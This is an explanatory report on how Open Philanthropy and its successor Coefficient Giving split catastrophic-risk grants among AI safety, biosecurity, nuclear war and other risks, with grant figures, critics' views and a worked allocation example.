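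One was the fall in assets. He thought most global health grants were fairly similar in value and close to the bar, so a small rise in the bar would rule out many of them. Catastrophic-risk grants varied more, and the best were far above the bar, so he thought global health should take more of the cuts when money was short. This fits poorly with Karnofsky's estimate that the new bar would have ruled out nearly half of past longtermist spending, although Karnofsky did not say how far the bar had risen.

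Berger estimated that the FTX collapse had cut expected future philanthropy on catastrophic risks by more than half. Under the logarithmic rule, that should have more than doubled the value of extra grants. The size of this effect depended on a forecast of FTX's giving that Berger called very wrong in hindsight.

The last reason, and the only one of the three that favoured AI over biosecurity, was the progress of AI. ChatGPT and similar systems had made AI risk a mainstream subject, but few other philanthropists were funding work on it. Governments were writing laws and setting up AI safety institutes, which gave grantees more chances to influence policy. Berger had also come to think AI would change the world more than he previously expected.

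### Influence on AI policy

As politicians took up AI risk in 2023, journalists began to ask whether Open Philanthropy had too much influence over the debate. Berger did not deny that it had considerable influence. He said its grantees had contributed to Britain's AI Safety Summit and the US executive order on AI, and he thought policymakers would have acted more slowly without the organisation's early work.

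He replied that its grantees disagreed deeply about the risks. For example, one group had found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, while the think tank RAND had reported that current models did not increase the danger. He also wanted more funders to enter the field.

The example shows that Open Philanthropy did not pay only for alarming results. But a funder can shape a debate by choosing which questions are studied, and both groups were studying the kind of catastrophe Open Philanthropy worried about. A year later Berger reported that a well-organised lobby against AI safety regulation had emerged. He had not expected such strong opposition, and wondered whether safety advocates had helped provoke it by overstepping.

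### Slow hiring

Some critics instead complained that Open Philanthropy was spending too little on AI. Many forecasters expected AI to match people at most intellectual work within ten years, so these critics thought a plan to double spending was far too cautious. Staff replied that the main obstacle to spending more was a shortage of qualified people to make the grants. One critic suggested that each grantmaker could give away more money per hour of work.

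Berger acknowledged in 2024 that he had hired too slowly. Between 2019 and 2022, catastrophic-risk grants grew more than sevenfold, but the number of programme staff only doubled. When interest in AI surged, there were too few staff to follow up all the opportunities.

In 2025 he wrote that technical AI safety spending in 2024 had been "too slow" and that the organisation was "playing catchup". A search for a senior outsider to run the programme had failed. The results of earlier technical grants had also disappointed the staff, who had been slow to see that better AI models were making this research more productive. For several years, nobody had clear responsibility for grants to improve the security of AI companies, for instance to stop thieves from copying their models.

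These admissions partly support the critics. More money in 2022 would have paid for research on weaker models, which could not yet show many of the behaviours that researchers wanted to study. The lack of staff is harder to excuse, because hiring takes time and the organisation had identified AI as a priority in 2016.

### The 2026 acceleration

In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Some teams planned to spend their time creating new organisations, which takes much more work per dollar at first. But Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

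It gave two reasons for the urgency. One was that many experts now expected transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking had also come to expect it sooner, largely because of rapid progress in AI systems, the rise of AI agents that write code, and unprecedented revenue growth at the leading companies. If transformative AI is that close, work that takes years to produce results has to start now.

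The second reason was that Coefficient Giving expected many new donors, partly because of the AI boom. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so funding their growth now should help them use later donations well. The FTX collapse had shown the danger of relying on such forecasts, and Coefficient Giving acknowledged that nobody knew how much money would come or when. If little comes, grantees that have expanded quickly may need Coefficient Giving to keep supporting them at their new size.

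Most of the organisation's catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million date from 2026. Its largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely even when it may be trying to deceive its users, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years.

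Coefficient Giving also made its decisions faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who has won a Fields Medal, got an initial $10 million to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. Larger grants and shorter investigations let each grantmaker give away more money, much as the critic had suggested, but leave fewer chances to catch a mistake. Staff time was still the main limit on the organisation's work.

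### Biosecurity's smaller share

The biosecurity programme concentrates on the worst pandemics, especially those that somebody might engineer. Berger's 2026 letter lists four lines of defence, which Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the programme, has set out:

- protective equipment, such as reusable rubber respirators, to keep people from breathing in a pathogen;
- changes to buildings and infrastructure that make infection less likely to spread;
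- detection systems that can spot a new pathogen without knowing in advance what to look for;
- medical treatments and vaccines that can be developed quickly once an outbreak begins.

Most of these measures would help against any pathogen. The programme also tries to prevent some threats from being created. One is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. An Open Philanthropy grantee worked with more than 30 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, on a warning about these bacteria published in *Science* in 2024.

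Progress in AI makes biosecurity more urgent too. When Coefficient Giving invited biosecurity proposals in spring 2026, it warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to develop, and that AI systems might one day use biotechnology to cause harm themselves. It expected to give more than $100 million to biosecurity that year and had passed $150 million by about September. The AI budget also pays for some work on biological risks, such as tests of whether AI models can help someone start a pandemic, so counting only the biosecurity budget somewhat understates spending on those risks.

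None of the organisation's annual updates or funding announcements from 2024 to 2026 explains why biosecurity received a smaller share. The staff may think AI is the greater danger, find more good AI projects to fund, or give weight to the large sums that governments already spend on biosecurity. The published figures do not show whether an 85% share for AI is too high or too low, because they do not measure how much good another dollar would do in each field.

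One critic in the discussion of *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* suspected that AI had taken most of the catastrophic-risk money and left only "breadcrumbs for pandemics". Its author replied with a quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants, which showed more money for AI and about the same for the other risks as over the previous five years or so. This suggests that AI's growth had not come out of the biosecurity budget, although the other risks' share of the total still shrank as AI funding grew. Biosecurity commitments have grown fivefold since 2024, which answers the complaint about the amount, but AI still receives more.

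In 2024 Berger said he expected to revisit the division between global health and catastrophic risks before the end of 2026. No outcome appears in his March 2026 letter or in the later announcement about AI and biosecurity. Even a published outcome might not explain the split between AI and biosecurity, since both count as catastrophic risks.

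## Why nuclear war and other risks received little

Berger passed over nuclear weapons in 2014 because other foundations already paid for work on them, even though he thought they could do as much harm as his three leading candidates. American philanthropists spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security, and he knew of no other catastrophic risk that received even $10 million from them. He did not yet know whether the nuclear funders had left important gaps.

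### The 2015 nuclear report

To look for those gaps, Open Philanthropy's staff interviewed 12 people who knew the field and completed *Nuclear Weapons Policy* in 2015. The staff found that foundations gave the field about $30 million a year. The MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York each gave around $10 million, and the Ploughshares Fund had a budget of about $8 million. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that gets most of its money from other sources, had a budget of $17 million to $18 million.

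Governments spent far more than foundations did. The US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons had requested $12.6 billion for 2016, including $1.9 billion to stop such weapons from spreading. But the staff understood that governments paid for very little of what foundations supported, such as policy research, training for experts, advocacy, and unofficial talks between experts and officials from rival countries.

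Excluding government money, which Berger had discounted when he ranked biosecurity first, nuclear security work received less than $50 million a year. That was still much more than foundations spent on biosecurity, so by this measure nuclear security was the more crowded field in 2014.

The staff also doubted that a new donor could do much to shrink nuclear arsenals. The United States and Russia owned about 15,300 of the world's 16,300 nuclear weapons, and their stockpiles had already been falling since the end of the Cold War. Relations between the two countries were poor, and the people the staff consulted saw few openings for another round of cuts. Carl Robichaud, who then made nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation, told Open Philanthropy that even the best American campaign would not influence President Putin (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Carl Robichaud on October 14,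 2014*, 2014).

The strongest evidence against this pessimism is the Nunn-Lugar Act, which Congress passed in 1991 to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Experts generally believe that research funded by the Carnegie Corporation and MacArthur played a major part in its passage. The programme dismantled 7,514 warheads, about 15% of all the weapons the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1991. Few foundation grants in any field have contributed to a result that large, though it depended on the collapse of the Soviet Union, which donors could not have brought about.

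The larger of the two gaps Open Philanthropy identified was work based outside the United States, which foundations funded very little. Robichaud thought such work might bring higher returns but advised new funders not to start there. Countries such as India, China and Russia had little tradition of independent policy research, and many people there resented foreign meddling in security matters. A donor would also need local staff to keep track of its grants.

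The smaller gap was advocacy within the United States. Robichaud said that MacArthur, the Carnegie Corporation and the Stanton Foundation did not fund it. Advocacy had a mixed record. Public pressure had helped get the New START arms treaty ratified in 2010, but the Senate had rejected a nuclear test ban treaty even though most Americans supported it.

The staff concluded that few suitable opportunities remained. They rated the danger of nuclear war below AI and biosecurity risks, partly because they could not easily see how even an extreme war would directly threaten humanity's survival. GiveWell's March 2015 update therefore left nuclear weapons out of the top two tiers. The reasons against starting overseas were good, but the case against American advocacy was weak. The staff had found that area neglected, with at least one recent success, but dropped it after what they called a "shallow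 investigation".

### Grants for research on nuclear winter

Open Philanthropy did fund research on how bad a nuclear war would be. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight, cool the planet and ruin harvests, an effect called nuclear winter. Some scholars had argued that a war between India and Pakistan, with 100 weapons striking cities, could put a billion people at risk of starvation. The staff thought that estimate was high because China had food reserves that would last for about two years after the war, people could eat crops that normally feed livestock, and high prices would push farmers to grow more.

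In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,982,206 over three years for Alan Robock of Rutgers University and Owen Brian Toon of the University of Colorado Boulder, two of the scientists whose work lay behind the billion figure. They planned to model the whole chain of events:

1. which nuclear wars are plausible;
2. how much would burn, and how much soot the fires would produce;
3. how the soot would spread and change in the atmosphere;
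4. how the climate would respond;
5. what would happen to farming and the oceans;
6. how all this would affect the economy and the food supply.

In April 2020, Open Philanthropy made a second grant of $3 million over three years (*Rutgers University — Nuclear Conflict Climate Modeling (2020)*).

Lili Xia, Robock, Toon and colleagues published their main famine estimates in *Nature Food* in 2022. They assumed countries would stop trading food. The smallest war they modeled, with 100 weapons about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, would leave roughly 255 million people without food by the end of the second year. A war between India and Pakistan with 250 larger weapons would leave about 2 billion without food, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion.

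The staff were right to think a billion was too high for the 100-weapon war, and the scientists they funded estimated about a quarter of that. But India and Pakistan had more than 300 weapons between them by 2022, and the estimates for larger wars are far higher than the one the staff had doubted. All of these estimates depend on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory estimated in 2018 that much less would get there, in which case far fewer people would starve.

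Open Philanthropy also recommended $5,250 for a researcher, Ann Garth, to study how climate change might affect dangers such as nuclear war. Together with the two Rutgers grants, this comes to $5,987,456. The total is a minimum, since grants with broader purposes may have paid for some nuclear work. It excludes $1.9 million given to the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2018, which Good Ventures' *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Projects to Reduce Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* shows was for biological risks.

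Coefficient Giving committed almost 60 times as much to AI in August 2026 alone. The three nuclear grants paid only for research into the causes and effects of nuclear war, not efforts to prevent it.

### After the MacArthur Foundation left

The argument that nuclear risk already had enough funders became weaker when the MacArthur Foundation, one of the field's two largest funders, withdrew. The foundation gave $100 million to nuclear work between 2015 and 2020, then a final $30 million between 2021 and 2023, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*.

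Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put total private funding at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur supplied about $15 million. She expected MacArthur's exit to leave a shortfall of only $5 million, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, planned to give about $10 million a year. But that money was to come from the FTX Future Fund, which closed when FTX collapsed. By December 2022 Longview was looking for other funders, according to an update to *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*. Without Longview's grants, total funding would fall to about $32 million a year after MacArthur left.

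Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that this had opened a gap for donors. He said annual funding had fallen from $50 million to $30 million, less than a third of what the film *Oppenheimer* cost. Experts with decades of experience would have to leave the field just as the danger seemed to be growing. Russia had reportedly considered using nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and China was on course to triple its arsenal. Longview's programme had only about $500,000 to grant in 2023, and Todd suggested that a group of smaller donors could give it $3 million or more a year.

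He was unsure that nuclear grants would do more good than grants for AI safety or biosecurity, so he did not think Open Philanthropy was obviously making a mistake, and he did not say it should have filled the gap. He addressed his case to donors who worried about catastrophes but were more sceptical about AI.

Some people replied that MacArthur had left because its grants were not achieving enough. An outside evaluation in 2020 partly supports this. The evaluators found that grantees had developed credible policy ideas and kept lines of communication open between governments, but they saw no clear path to the foundation's main goals, which included an international agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. Defenders of the field answered that the evaluators had judged one ambitious strategy, which had been unlucky. In 2018, halfway through the strategy, the United States pulled out of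 the nuclear deal with Iran. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that large diplomatic goals are hard to reach, but weak evidence about research, training or unofficial talks.

Another reply was that private money is such a small part of all spending on nuclear risk that losing some of it hardly matters. If everyone spends a total of $4 billion a year, losing all $47 million would cut that by only 1.2%. Toma responded that the US government spends $63.4 billion a year on nuclear weapons in pursuit of its own security, and she thought somebody outside government needed to check its decisions. Spending on arms inspections should count as money for preventing nuclear war, unlike spending on missiles, but it doesn't pay for the independent research and advocacy that foundations support.

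If only private money counts, as Berger had argued for biosecurity, nuclear security used to be the more crowded field, but biosecurity now is. Private donors give nuclear security a few tens of millions of dollars a year, while Coefficient Giving alone committed over $150 million to biosecurity in the first nine months or so of 2026. Crowdedness was a fair reason to pass over nuclear weapons in 2014, but it is no longer a reason to prefer biosecurity. The case for leaving out nuclear weapons now has to rest on the size of the risk or on what grants can achieve.

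### How the answer depends on the budget

Under the logarithmic rule, a cause can warrant nothing from a small budget and a lot from a large one. In an invented example, AI, biosecurity and nuclear war have weights (the k in that rule) of 8, 2 and 1, and other donors give $30 million a year to nuclear war and nothing to AI or biosecurity.

| Yearly budget | AI | Biosecurity | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
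| $100 million | $80 million | $20 million | $0 |
| $300 million | $240 million | $60 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $749 million | $187 million | $64 million |

With $100 million to spend, the funder gives $80 million to AI and $20 million to biosecurity. The value of the next dollar is a cause's weight divided by its funding, which is 8/80, or 0.1, for AI and the same for biosecurity, but only 1/30, or about 0.03, for nuclear war. As the budget grows, returns in AI and biosecurity fall, reaching 1/30 at $300 million. Every cause gets a share of any money beyond that. At $1 billion, the funder and the other donors have $1.03 billion between them, and nuclear war should receive one-eleventh of it, or about $94 million. The other donors already supply $30 million of that, so the funder should add $64 million.

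Open Philanthropy committed $198 million to AI and biosecurity in 2024, so under these weights, nuclear war would still have received nothing that year. The $416 million committed in 2025 would have justified about $10 million for nuclear war. If other donors still gave $50 million, as they did before MacArthur's exit, nuclear war would get nothing until the budget passed $500 million.

The result is very sensitive to the weights and to what counts as outside money. If nuclear war had a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, it would get nothing until the budget reached $3 billion. Treating even 1% of the US government's $63.4 billion as spending on risk reduction would push the threshold above $6.6 billion. Outside money for AI or biosecurity would lower the threshold, since the funder would have less to do in those areas.

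The example also treats money as the only limit. A new cause needs specialist staff and the attention of the people who approve the grants, and it needs about as much of both whether the programme gives away $5 million or $60 million.

### Good Ventures' limits on new causes

Leaders' attention became the explicit constraint in 2024, when Good Ventures announced that by default it would not expand into new causes in the near term. It had added many programmes in a few years, and each took up a lot of its leaders' time. They wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that they felt more committed to. Good Ventures said that it had made the decision itself, without Open Philanthropy's staff, and that it was "very likely" leaving significant opportunities for other donors.

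This makes a nuclear programme less likely, but it can't explain the low funding in the nine years before 2024. The rule also has exceptions. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again willing to consider research on whether AI systems could have moral status, which it had declined to fund the year before.

### Who funds nuclear work now

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) describes the corporation as the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security. Carnegie has given the field about $180 million since 1983. In 2025 it announced a joint fund, the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, with Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens.

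The consortium funded 12 of the nearly 500 applications it received in its first round, for a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). One grant pays a University of Wisconsin–Madison team $491,000 to model the effects of nuclear war, much as Open Philanthropy had paid Robock and Toon to do. About $3 million of the Carnegie Corporation's $8.2 million went to consortium projects, so the two announcements total a little under $11 million.

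Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the first round drew more than $68 million in promising proposals. That suggests a new donor could find plenty to fund, whereas Open Philanthropy's staff concluded the opposite in 2015. However, Longview is raising money for its own fund, and a promising proposal may look weaker after closer investigation.

A second round opened in April 2026, with grants of $50,000 to $1 million. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) lists the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, as an additional member, but does not list Coefficient Giving. Decisions are due by late autumn or winter.

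### Climate change, geoengineering and geomagnetic storms

**Climate change** was the most crowded of the risks Berger considered, and Open Philanthropy made only occasional grants for it. In 2017 it gave $3 million to an efficient-cooling programme meant to accompany a global phase-down of planet-warming refrigerants (*Open Philanthropy's ClimateWorks Foundation — Kigali Cooling Efficiency Program (2017)*). In 2022 it gave $10 million for clean energy in Asia. That grant came from its global health and wellbeing side, according to Longterm Wiki's *Tara Climate Foundation — Clean Energy Transition in Asia*, so it did not compete with AI or biosecurity for catastrophic-risk money.

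**Solar geoengineering** received more than twice as much funding as nuclear war. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Solar Radiation Management"* lists six grants between 2015 and 2021 totaling $12.9 million, and Open Philanthropy's *American University — Solar Geoengineering Initiative* adds $200,000 in 2022. More than half of the total went to one grantee in 2021 for research in poorer countries. Open Philanthropy staff wrote in *The Degrees Initiative — General Support (2021)* that governments and philanthropists still largely neglected how to govern the technology.

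Crowdedness therefore cannot explain why Berger's second choice never became a major programme. In 2015, GiveWell's staff worried instead that the field had so few researchers that a specialist would have to persuade people to enter it, and the staff were unsure that this was wise. AI had the same problem at the time, but by GiveWell's next update, in September 2015, the AI field was growing quickly enough that the staff thought it might need a full-time specialist. They made hiring for AI and biosecurity their priority for the following six months.

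**Geomagnetic storms** became a lower priority for different reasons. Even a continent-wide blackout would probably not threaten civilisation, and Roodman, who finished his investigation in 2015, thought a catastrophe less likely than some earlier writers had claimed. He did not dismiss the danger, because good records go back only 30 to 150 years, and Open Philanthropy published his view that governments were paying it too little attention. He told GiveWell's readers that research costing millions of dollars might prevent damage costing hundreds of billions or more. In September 2015 Karnofsky wrote only that the staff might look into funding research on power grids "at some point".
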